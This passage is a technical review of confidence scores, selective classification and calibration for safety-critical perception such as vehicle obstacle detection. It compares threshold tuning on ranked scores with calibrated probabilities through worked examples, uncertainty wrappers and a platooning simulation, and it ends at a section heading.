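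The argument shows that fault detection doesn't depend on calibration. Engineers can still check calibration, though. The true uncertainty of a single scene is unknown, but they can compare the stated probabilities with error frequencies over many scenes, using the same test set on which they count faults. Aravantinos and Schlicht limit their claim to fault detection. They begin by noting that robots use probabilities throughout, for example to merge sensor data and to predict how others will behave.

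### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold may look good on validation data partly by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposes an algorithm that allows for this, selection with guaranteed risk. The user chooses the highest acceptable selective risk and a small probability δ that the true risk will exceed the limit the algorithm reports.

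Unlike Chow's rule, the algorithm doesn't need costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv think that meaningful costs are hard to name in many applications, and give the example of deciding when an autopilot should disengage. It also makes no assumption about the scores except that a higher one indicates at least as much confidence. It works as follows:

1. Sort the labeled validation cases by score, from least to most confident.
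2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold, and accept every case that scores at least as high.
3. Count the accepted cases, n, and the wrong ones among them, e.
4. Calculate an upper limit b on the true selective risk at this threshold.
5. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway toward the least confident case still in question. Otherwise, try a higher one in the same way.
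6. Stop after k trials, where k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of validation cases, rounded up. Return the last threshold and its limit b.

The limit b in step 4 is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors among n cases if the true error rate is b. So b is the error rate at which a result this good would be a very lucky one, with a chance of only δ / k. The algorithm divides δ by k because each trial is another opportunity for luck to mislead it.

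For example, suppose the engineers have 10,000 labeled reports from the second camera component, whose reports fall into bands A to D, and want a selective risk of at most 1%, with δ at 0.001. The algorithm makes 14 trials. The middle report is in band A, so the first trial accepts that band's 6,000 reports, of which 12 are wrong. The limit b is about 0.52%, well below the target. The second trial lowers the threshold into band B and accepts 8,500 reports, of which 62 are wrong. The observed risk is only 0.73%, but b is about 1.15%, which is above the target. The remaining trials close in on the boundary between the two bands, and the algorithm ends up accepting only band A.

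The algorithm does not need calibrated probabilities. The engineers could replace the stated probabilities with any four numbers in the same order, and it would accept the same reports. Geifman and El-Yaniv proved that the limits from all the trials hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires the validation cases to be independent random draws from the same source as the cases the component will handle in use.

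A poor score leaves the limits valid but makes them less useful. If the component gave every report the same score, the algorithm could only accept them all and return a limit far above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn of this for scores that rank badly. A good ranking lets the vehicle accept more reports at the same risk.

A risk target also isn't a substitute for a cost-based threshold. Suppose the engineers collect 100,000 labeled reports, with the same error frequencies in each band. Bands A and B now contain 620 wrong reports out of 85,000, and b falls to about 0.85%, so the algorithm accepts both bands. The expected cost per 10,000 reports then rises from 5,200 to 7,700, even though the algorithm has better data and meets its target, because the low error rate in band A again offsets the higher rate in band B. Engineers who know their costs can avoid this problem by checking each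 band separately.

### Results on image datasets

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a network that was right on about 93.5% of the images. They used about 5,000 labeled images to set the thresholds and another 5,000 to check the result, with δ at 0.001.

| Target selective risk | Coverage on the checking images | Selective risk on the checking images | Reported limit b |
|---|---|---|---|
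| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 2.98% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 3.99% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 6.00% |

The error rate on the images the network accepted stayed below the reported limit at all six targets. Rejecting about a fifth of the images cut this rate from about 6.5% to below 1%.

However, all six reported limits are tighter than the equation gives. For the 1% target, the algorithm accepted about 3,911 of the images used to set the threshold, and the network misclassified about 31 of them. With δ at 0.001, the equation gives a limit of about 1.5% for these counts. If the true error rate were 0.99%, the reported limit, the network would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, far more often than δ allows. Engineers who apply the equation as written should therefore expect lower coverage than the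 table shows.

On ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv report a guaranteed error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They also compared two confidence scores there, counting only the best guess. One was the largest softmax value, and the other measured how much the answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other. On the smaller datasets, the two scores performed almost identically.

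### Corrupted images

Jaeger and colleagues used the same algorithm to answer the objection that engineers need calibrated scores to set a meaningful threshold. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. The scores came from ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate the probability the classifier gave the correct category. They set the target risk at 15%, tried several values of δ and chose the thresholds on validation images.

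On ordinary test images, the selective risk was near or below the target. The paper takes this as evidence that reliable decisions don't require calibration. A 15% error rate would be far too high for an obstacle detector, so the experiment tests the method but not whether it is fit for use in a vehicle.

They then tested the thresholds on images with 15 types of corruption from a standard benchmark, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of intensity. The selective risk rose above the target, and the guarantees began to fail, starting with those that had the largest δ. This is expected, because a smaller δ gives a more cautious threshold, which leaves more room for the risk to rise. Jaeger and colleagues call guarantees under unknown changes in the data an open problem. They suggest that the test could still give practitioners a rough idea of how far the risk might rise,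 and that a smaller δ might offset some expected change.

That protection would be fragile, because the margin that δ adds covers sampling error and so shrinks as the validation set grows. In the vehicle example, the limit for bands A and B fell from 1.15% to 0.85% with ten times as much data. Engineers with a very large validation set would have almost no margin left for fog, even with a small δ.

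Corruption can worsen a classifier's ranking as well as its accuracy. In the same study, the area under the risk-coverage curve for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 rose from about 0.07 on ordinary images to 0.29 on corrupted ones, so the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, roughly quadrupled. This measure combines the effects of additional errors and worse ranking. Rabanser and Papernot separated them by measuring how far a classifier falls short of an ideal ranking of its own predictions, in which every correct prediction ranks above every error. This gap grew as the corruption of CIFAR-10 images became more severe. It also grew in cancer detection when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images. Good ranking on validation data therefore doesn't guarantee good ranking in fog, and moving the threshold wouldn't fix the ranking.

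### Whether recalibration helps the fallback

If ranking is all that matters, recalibrating the scores should make no difference to the fallback once the engineers have tuned its threshold. Rabanser and Papernot note that Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration can make a classifier worse at deciding when to abstain, while Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling can improve those decisions. Rabanser and Papernot explain the conflict by pointing out that "calibration" covers methods that affect the order of the cases in very different ways.

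Their explanation relies on the selective classification gap, which is the accuracy an ideal ordering would achieve at a given coverage minus the classifier's accuracy on the cases it accepts. If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, the ideal accuracy is 100% at any coverage c up to a, and a / c above that. For a component that is right 98% of the time, the ideal accuracy at 99% coverage is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 99%.

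Rabanser and Papernot give an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

- Irreducible noise. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- Approximation error. The trained classifier is worse than the best possible one on the cases it accepts.
- Ranking error. The score selects the wrong cases to accept.
- Statistical noise. The test set is finite, so the measured gap differs from the true one.
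- Everything else, mainly imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

The ranking error is the average chance of being correct among the cases that the best possible selection would accept, minus the same average for the cases that the score selects. In the earlier example with sun glare, band C has a true error probability of 0.4% and band B has one of 2%, but the component gives band C the higher stated error probability. If the vehicle accepts 70% of the reports, the best selection is bands A and C, with an average error probability of about 0.23%. The score selects band A and 1,000 reports from band B, with an average of about 0.46%. The ranking error is therefore about 0.23 percentage points.

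A strictly increasing recalibration curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't reduce this error. Other methods change the order or create ties, as the table shows.

| Method | What it does to the order of the cases | Effect on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing curve fitted to the scores | Nothing | None, if the threshold moves too |
| Histogram binning | Gives many cases the same score | Usually worse |
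| Temperature scaling with many classes | Swaps some pairs | Small, sometimes an improvement |
| Vector or Dirichlet scaling, which adjusts each class separately | Can reorder cases widely | Often worse |
| Averaging several networks | Reorders cases using new information | Usually better |

Rabanser and Papernot cite Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) as finding that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered AUC in selective classification. They group isotonic regression with the methods that leave the gap unchanged. This is only approximately right, because the fitted curve usually has flat stretches, which also create ties.

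### Why temperature scaling can reorder cases

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the cases because the confidence score depends on every class, not just the winning one. If T is the number that divides the raw outputs, and a class's raw output is d below the highest, the confidence is

1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−d / T) over all the other classes).

With two classes, each case has only one d, the gap between the top logit and the other logit, so the case with the larger d has the higher confidence at any temperature T. With more classes, two cases can reach similar confidence with different sets of gaps, and changing T can then reverse their order.

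Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. For one image, the raw outputs are −2, −3 and −3, so both other classes are 1 behind the top class. For another, the outputs are 0, −0.1 and −3, so one class is almost level with the top class and the other is far behind.

| Temperature T | Confidence for the first image | Confidence for the second image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
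| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

At a temperature of 1, a threshold would reject the second image before the first, but at 3 the order would be reversed. Raising the temperature brings the classes' probabilities closer together. In the second image, one class is already almost level with the winner and has little room to gain on it, whereas in the first image both of the other classes gain.

Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be very rare, because two images have exactly equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This reasoning seems too strong, since a pair swaps places whenever its temperature of equal confidence lies between 1 and the T that the engineers choose. In the example, any T above about 1.7 swaps the pair. Rabanser and Papernot's experiments are better evidence that the overall effect is small.

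### Experiments on the gap

In their temperature scaling experiment on three image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-100, they also tested two other sources of confidence scores. One was self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain images during training. The other was a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks. They averaged all results over five training runs.

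Temperature scaling left the gap almost the same, self-adaptive training slightly improved both the gap and the ECE, and the ensembles reduced the gap most. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of car photographs. This fits the view that better ranking helps a fallback, and that better calibration helps little unless the ranking also improves. However, an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one, which a vehicle maker would have to pay for.

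They also checked whether the scores lacked useful ranking information by training a small additional network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether the classifier would be wrong. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the features contain useful information that the score lacks. On CIFAR-10, the network improved on the scores very little. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but not better than the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On the car photographs, it improved on every method except the ensemble. Engineers could run the same check on an obstacle detector before concluding that its errors are unavoidable.

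Rabanser and Papernot use this check to connect ranking with multicalibration, which is calibration within many subgroups of inputs. They draw on Gollakota and colleagues (2025), who show that such an extra network can beat the classifier's confidence only if the classifier is miscalibrated within some subgroup. A score that is calibrated within enough subgroups must therefore also rank well, which ordinary calibration does not guarantee.

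Rabanser and Papernot repeated some of these tests on language models, using the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and the confidence score was the probability of the answer's first token. The researchers combined the gap across all coverage levels into a single number, which is zero when the ordering is ideal.

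| Model and questions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 |

The larger model had the smaller gap on both tests. The smaller model's gap on MMLU was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter, which means much of the gap comes from questions whose answers are hard to predict. Temperature scaling again lowered the ECE without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

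This is a small test, and Rabanser and Papernot call it preliminary. Researchers haven't agreed on how to turn a language model's token probabilities into a score for abstaining, and small changes to the prompt can have a larger effect than the choice of method. The results support the view that good ranking is enough for multiple-choice answers, but they don't cover models that write free text or take a series of actions.

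### Conditions for relying on ranking

The experiments on ordinary test data support the view as long as the labeled data represent the conditions of use. Random draws from a fixed image dataset easily meet this condition. A vehicle's camera, however, produces several reports a second, and consecutive reports show nearly the same scene, so 10,000 of them may hold only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. Rare errors also take a lot of data to rule out. To show a selective risk below one in a million with δ at 0.001, the algorithm would need about ten million independent accepted reports without an error. A threshold can also stop working when the base rate or the equipment changes, even if the ranking stays the same.

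The costs must also be stable. On a busy highway, a sudden stop might cost 5 units instead of 1 because of the traffic behind, which would raise the vehicle's threshold from 1% to 5%. The vehicle should then accept band B, which it should reject on a quiet street. Engineers who rely on ranking can set a separate threshold for each situation they foresee, using the same validation data if the error frequencies are similar. But if the costs can take any value while the vehicle is driving, the engineers need a threshold for every cost ratio, and a complete list of those thresholds contains the same information as the calibration curve.

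Finally, the score must serve only to decide between accepting an output and falling back. If a vehicle instead slows down gradually as confidence falls, or weighs the camera's score against one from a radar, there is no single threshold to tune, and the size of the score affects what the vehicle does. Jaeger and colleagues limit their claim to uses that don't interpret the raw values, which excludes these cases.

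## The case that scores must be calibrated probabilities

Tuning a threshold requires labeled data and knowledge of how bad each kind of mistake is. Researchers who ask for calibrated scores are thinking of systems whose safety logic lacks one of these, for instance because another company builds the component or because how bad it is to stop changes from minute to minute.

### The probability as an interface

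Calibrated probabilities let separate teams build a component and the safety logic that uses it without knowing the details of each other's work. Suppose a supplier makes the camera component and a vehicle maker designs the safety logic. If the component reports calibrated error probabilities, the vehicle maker can set the threshold by dividing the cost of a stop by the cost of an accepted error. It can change the threshold whenever those costs change, and the supplier can keep its validation data to itself. If the score only ranks reports, the vehicle maker cannot interpret a value of 0.004 until someone counts the errors at that value.

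Speaker recognition has long used scores in this way. A speaker verifier compares two recordings and scores how strongly they suggest the same voice. With calibrated scores, according to *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013), the threshold follows directly from the costs. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials*, give the rule. A calibrated verifier reports a likelihood ratio r, which is how many times more probable the score is if one person made both recordings than if two people did. The user accepts the match if

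r ≥ C_fa × (1 − π) / (C_miss × π),

where C_fa is the cost of accepting an impostor, C_miss is the cost of rejecting a genuine speaker and π is the base rate of genuine speakers. If an accepted impostor costs a bank ten times as much as a rejected customer and half of all callers are impostors, the threshold is 10. If only one caller in ten is an impostor, it drops to about 1.1. The verifier can't learn the base rate from the recordings, and the bank doesn't need to know how the verifier works. An error probability differs from a likelihood ratio in that it already has a base rate built in.

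People who commission learned components also tend to state their needs as probabilities. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) gives the example of a medical tool that must not label regions of a CT scan unless it is 99.5% certain. Another example is a factory where fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave with a defect that the inspection software missed. The medical rule applies to each case, so it needs calibrated scores. The factory could meet its limit with a well-ranked score and a tuned threshold, because the limit applies to all its products together.

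### Costs that change while driving

The second camera component, whose reports fall into bands A to D, shows how much a change in cost can matter. Its threshold was right for a street where a stop costs 1 unit. On a highway with a truck close behind, a stop might cost 10 units, while an accepted wrong report still costs 100. The cost-based threshold then rises from 0.01 to 0.1. With recalibrated scores, the vehicle accepts bands A, B and C and brakes only for the 500 reports in band D, at a cost of 1,200 + 5,000 + 8,000 + 5,000 = 19,200. If it keeps the street threshold, a stated probability of 0.004, it brakes for 4,000 reports at a cost of 41,200. Accepting every report, with no fallback at all, would cost only 29,200.

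| Cost of a stop | Cost-based threshold | Cost with recalibrated scores | Cost with the threshold tuned for the street | Cost with stated probabilities at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 7,700 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 13,700 | 21,200 | 16,700 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 19,200 | 41,200 | 19,200 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 21,700 | 61,200 | 29,200 |

The last column shows why the probabilities have to be right over the whole range of costs. When a stop costs 1 unit, all the regret comes from band B. At a cost of 5 it comes from band C, and at 15 from band D. At 10 there is none, only because band D's stated probability happens to equal the new threshold. A team can ignore errors in the other bands if it knows its one cost ratio, but a supplier can't because its many customers may have different ratios.

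Supporters of the ranking view can fairly reply that engineers who kept the 10,000 labeled reports can search them again for the threshold with the lowest cost. At a stop cost of 10, they will find a threshold at a stated probability of 0.1, which also gives a cost of 19,200. Brümmer and colleagues accept that the methods are equivalent when a higher score always means stronger evidence, but they object that a directly tuned threshold is fixed, while the threshold for a calibrated score changes with the costs.

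The disagreement is partly about convenience. Re-tuning is easy if one team owns the component, the labeled data and the safety logic, and the vehicle meets only a few kinds of situation. It is impractical if the supplier won't release its data, if a hundred customers each weigh errors differently, or if the danger of stopping depends on how far back the following truck is at that moment.

Some users try to avoid specifying costs for errors. In speaker verification, they often collect recordings of impostors and set the threshold so that the verifier accepts, say, 1% of them. Brümmer and colleagues object that a badly chosen rate does the same damage as a badly chosen cost, and that the 1% is exact only for the recordings used to set the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm addresses the second objection, at least for new cases from the same source, by adding a margin for sampling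 error, but someone still has to choose the rate.

### Two costs for one detector

Designers may rely on the theoretical threshold, so evaluators in speaker recognition test whether it works. They report an actual detection cost, measured at the threshold calculated from the stated costs and base rate, and a minimum detection cost, measured at the threshold that turned out best on the test data. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which each system's final result is a weighted average of its actual costs over several sources of recordings. The organizers also compute the minimum cost for each source.

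Both costs use the same scores in the same order, so the difference between them, the miscalibration regret, comes from wrong score values. For the second camera component at a stop cost of 1, the actual cost is 7,700 and the minimum is 5,200, so the regret is 2,500.

*A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) plots the two error rates over a range of base rates. It divides each by the error rate of a system that ignores the recordings and always gives the answer the base rate favors. A value above 1 means using the score is worse than ignoring it.

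This can happen even to a score that ranks almost perfectly. Brümmer and colleagues tested a standard verifier on three sets of recordings. On one set, of very clean speech, its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often) was about 0.1%. With perfect calibration, the overall error rate can't exceed either the equal error rate or the error rate of a system that ignores the recordings. On the clean speech, the actual error rate was far above both limits because the verifier had been calibrated on a different kind of recording. A more complex version, trained on more varied data, was much better calibrated on all three sets.

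The result is evidence against using ranking as a substitute for calibration, because the scores were ranked very well but the decisions at the theoretical threshold were still bad. It is also a warning to anyone who relies on the interface, since the verifier gave no sign that its values were no longer correct. A new threshold tuned on some of the clean recordings would probably have reduced the error rate to about 0.1%. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) warns that the theoretical threshold usually leads to poor decisions with uncalibrated scores.

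### Risk scores in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when one risk score informs several treatments with different side effects. Medical statisticians judge such a score by its net benefit,

share of patients rightly treated − (t / (1 − t)) × share of patients needlessly treated,

where t is the risk above which the treatment is worthwhile. They compare the result with two policies that need no score, treating everyone and treating no one. If either policy does better at some value of t, they call the score clinically harmful.

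In the vehicle, braking corresponds to treatment. With a stop cost of 10, the threshold tuned for the street produces 280 useful stops and 3,720 needless ones in 10,000 reports, for a net benefit of 0.028 − 0.372 / 9, or about −0.013. Never braking has a net benefit of zero, so the unchanged threshold is harmful by the medical definition. Recalibrated scores give a net benefit of about +0.011.

Rothblum and Yona describe simulations by Van Calster and Vickers (2015) in which miscalibration could make risk models clinically harmful. They also cite a real case from Collins and Altman (2012), in which the Framingham score, which predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, overestimated the risk of patients in British general practice. Using the score did more harm than good for treatments with a risk threshold of about 20% or higher.

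Rothblum and Yona's own contribution is the cautious threshold described earlier, which limits the worst-case regret. If each stated probability may be off by up to α, and t is below one half, the formula is

- t, if t is at least α
- 2t − α, if t is between α / 2 and α
- 0, if t is at most α / 2.

For the vehicle on the street, t is 0.01. If the stated probabilities are off by at most half a percentage point, the threshold stays at 0.01. If they may be off by 1.5 points, it drops to 0.005, and if they may be off by 2 points, it drops to zero and the vehicle brakes at every report. On the highway, where t is 0.1, an error of 2 points does not change the threshold. The lower the cost-based threshold, the more accurate the probabilities have to be, and a component that guards against rare and severe accidents will have a very low threshold.

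If engineers know only the ECE, the formula leads to even more cautious decisions, because all the error might be in the group that matters. The four bands have an ECE of 2.1 points, and a vehicle that applied the formula on the street would brake at practically every report, at a cost of about 10,000. Taking the stated probabilities at face value costs 7,700, so guarding against the worst case can cost more than ignoring the miscalibration.

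Rothblum and Yona got similar results with records of 2,159 brain-injury patients, 23% of whom died within six months. They predicted those deaths with logistic regression. When they trained the model on few patients, the cautious threshold improved the average net benefit, but with more training data, a large allowance for miscalibration reduced it. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen, and at some thresholds, using it for that group was worse than using no model. A cautious threshold with an allowance of 20 points removed almost all the harm.

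### Overconfidence and underconfidence

A component can be overconfident or underconfident, and average measures such as ECE treat both alike. Suppose the true error probability of some reports is 2%. Estimates of 0.4% and 3.6% are both off by 1.6 points, but in a vehicle the first is far more dangerous, because accepting a wrong report does much more harm than stopping needlessly.

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, take their answer from target tracking, the estimation of an object's position from noisy measurements. Trackers that claim too much precision can lose the object, so engineers in that field check specifically for overconfidence. Sumler and colleagues' entropic calibration difference (ECD) does the same for classifiers. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the average of

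(p − x) × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If p is the stated error probability, a positive average indicates overconfidence. In the example above, the component that states 0.4% scores about +0.088 and the one that states 3.6% about −0.053, so the dangerous mistake counts for more.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) argues that a gap between confidence and accuracy should be measured relative to the stated error probability, since a gap of 5 points matters far more at 95% confidence than at 55%. Its calibrated size ratio (CSR) adds up 1 / (stated error probability) over all wrong outputs and divides by the number of cases. The CSR is about 1 for a calibrated component. A CSR of 10 means that the errors would be normal for a calibrated component that had handled ten times as many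 cases. The paper proves that a classifier can have an ECE close to zero and an arbitrarily high CSR, because a single error at near-certain confidence hardly affects the ECE but can greatly raise the CSR.

For the second camera component, the CSR is 3.0. Their formula for the random variation of the ratio gives a standard deviation of about 0.26, so 3.0 is nearly eight standard deviations above the value for a calibrated component. The table shows how much each band contributes to each measure. The CSR column uses the excess over the calibrated value.

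| Band | Share of the ECE | Share of the ECD | Share of the excess CSR | Share of the regret on the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 6% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 19% | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 29% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| D | 49% | 31% | 5% | 0% |

Both new measures put more weight on band B than ECE does, and CSR puts the most, but neither accounts for the costs. When a stop costs 15 units, all the regret is in band D, which CSR weights least. The new measures give better warning than ECE for a component whose threshold will be low, but they don't replace calculating regret once the costs are known.

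Both measures also average positive and negative terms, so underconfidence in one group can hide overconfidence in another. Each also gives a perfect result to some useless scores. A component that always states a 50% error probability has an ECD of zero, and one that gives every report the base rate has a CSR of 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore recommend pairing CSR with a measure of how well the scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. They also tested CSR on fifteen real datasets and found that standard recalibration methods can leave a classifier dangerously overconfident.

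### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, proposes an uncertainty wrapper, software that surrounds a learned component and attaches an error probability to each output without looking inside the component. The wrapper builds the preference for caution into the score by reporting an upper bound on the error probability at a stated confidence level. This is the same kind of bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm gives, but it applies to a group of similar cases instead of to all accepted outputs together.

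Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain how the wrapper works. Developers first list quality factors, which are conditions that might make the component err, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and choose ways to measure them, such as a rain sensor. They then train a decision tree to split the cases by these factors into groups with similar error rates. Next, they run labeled data through the tree and count the wrong outputs in each group. These data must represent the conditions of use and must not have been used to build the tree. From the counts, they calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate. The wrapper also estimates the chance that the vehicle is outside the conditions the component was built for, for instance by checking its GPS position.

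A wrapper can improve the ranking of reports as well as their calibration, because it uses information that the component's own score may lack. In band A, separate counts for day and night distinguished risky reports from safe ones with the same score.

Using the upper bound makes the vehicle stop more often. Suppose the four bands are the groups of such a tree. A standard binomial calculation at 99.9% confidence gives upper bounds of about 0.45%, 3.0%, 11% and 37% for observed error rates of 0.2%, 2%, 8% and 30%. On the street, the vehicle makes the same decisions as with recalibrated scores. On the highway, band C's bound of 11% exceeds the 10% threshold, so the vehicle brakes for 1,000 more reports and the cost rises from 19,200 to 21,200. With more data, the bound would move closer to 8% and the vehicle would no longer brake for these reports.

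Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested uncertainty wrappers on a network that recognizes German traffic signs, using images with simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects. They required 99.9% confidence and at least 200 calibration images in each group. The network misread about 7.9% of the test images. A wrapper that judged a majority vote over successive images could report an error probability of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The basic wrapper, which judged one image at a time, erred almost entirely toward caution, with overconfidence making up less than 1% of its measured miscalibration.

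The group sizes limit how low the bound on the error rate can go. With 200 images and no errors, the binomial bound at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%. To get below 1%, a group needs at least 688 images without an error. The calibration images also came from only 392 series, each showing one sign, and the researchers reused these series under 28 simulated conditions. If the calculation treats these images as independent, the bounds are lower than the evidence supports.

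Gerber and colleagues discuss another weakness of the tree. It puts each case into exactly one group, so the reported probability can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 meters. They tried five ways to smooth these jumps in simulated pedestrian detection. All five worked, and random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising by Brier score. But the smoother versions were harder for experts to check and took more computing time.

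Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, used wrappers for a task that needs more than a ranking. Their networks identified types of blood cell in samples from 100 healthy donors. Doctors need the share of each cell type, so the researchers added up each cell's error probability to get lower and upper limits for the count. For example, if a network labels 100 cells as lymphocytes with an error probability of 2% each, and 900 as something else with 1% each, the lymphocyte count lies between 98 and 109. Replacing these probabilities with other numbers in the same order would make the limits meaningless.

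### Four ways to use the reported probability

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes what safety logic can do with such numbers. Its example is platooning, in which one truck follows another at a short distance. The follower must be able to stop in time even if the leader brakes as hard as its tires' grip on the road allows. A learned component estimates this grip as a friction coefficient, where a higher value means the leader can brake harder. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because the follower then drives too close. The traditional solution has no learned component and always assumes the highest possible friction.

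They propose four patterns, which differ in what the component reports and in whether the acceptable error probability is constant.

| Pattern | What the component reports | What the safety logic does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | One friction value and the probability that it is too low | Uses the value if this probability is within a fixed limit, and otherwise assumes the worst case |
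| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | The same | The same, with a limit that depends on the situation |
| Safety margin selector | For every possible friction value, the probability that it is too low | Uses the lowest value whose probability is within a fixed limit |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | The same as for the safety margin selector | The same, with a limit that depends on the situation |

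The uncertainty supervisor triggers a fallback when uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, which engineers could in principle tune for any well-ranked score. The adaptive supervisor changes its limit with the situation, so it needs correct values at every limit it might use. A lower speed, for example, could justify a higher limit because a collision would do less harm. Groß and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 forbids dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need less rigor than it should.

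A safety margin selector depends the most on calibrated probabilities. It uses them to decide how cautious a friction value to choose, so it has no single yes-or-no decision to tune. If several inputs are uncertain, each gets a share of the acceptable error probability.

### The platooning simulation

To find out what the patterns are worth, Groß and colleagues simulated platoons in different weather. The safe distance is

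d = v_F × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_F + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_F) − v_L² / (2 × b_L),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its acceleration before it reacts, b_F is the braking it can be sure of and b_L is the hardest braking the leader can manage. Only the last term depends on the leader's friction.

Both trucks drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h. Typical friction values were 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow and 0.14 on ice. The component's errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.02 in perfect conditions to 0.075 on ice. A driver supervised the system half of the time. The acceptable probability of a value that was too low was 10⁻⁵ with supervision and 10⁻⁶ without it.

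| Method | Average safe distance, reaction time 0.1 s | Average safe distance, reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction, no learned component | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One error estimate for all conditions, fixed at design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
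| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The adaptive safety margin selector cut the distance by 4.3 meters at both reaction times, which is about 29% at the short one and 13% at the long one. Most of the gain over the plain supervisor came from reporting a probability for every friction value, which saved about 2 meters. Changing the limit with the situation saved only about 0.3 meters. With normally distributed errors, raising the limit from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ shrinks the safety margin by only about half a standard deviation. The interface argument relies on costs that vary by situation, but in this example they mattered much less than the detail in the component's report.

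The simulation used the same distribution to generate the errors and to calculate the reported probabilities, so the probabilities were perfectly calibrated by design. It shows the benefit of correct probabilities, but not whether a real friction estimator could supply them. Groß and colleagues justify the normal distribution with the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent influences is roughly normal. That approximation is usually good near the middle of a distribution but can be poor in the tails, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ lies almost five standard deviations from the mean.

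The gains also depend on an accurate component. When the true friction was 0.9 and the standard deviation was 0.1, no pattern did better than assuming the worst case. To confirm a probability of 10⁻⁶ by counting errors, developers would also need millions of independent, error-free cases for each group of road conditions that has its own estimate.

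## Combining scores from several components or successive frames

A vehicle usually has several scores to act on, because it may carry a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and each sensor reports several times a second. Fusion combines these reports or their scores. Even if every component ranks its own reports perfectly, the fused score can rate a dangerous situation as safer than a less dangerous one.

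### Correct rankings that combine into a wrong one

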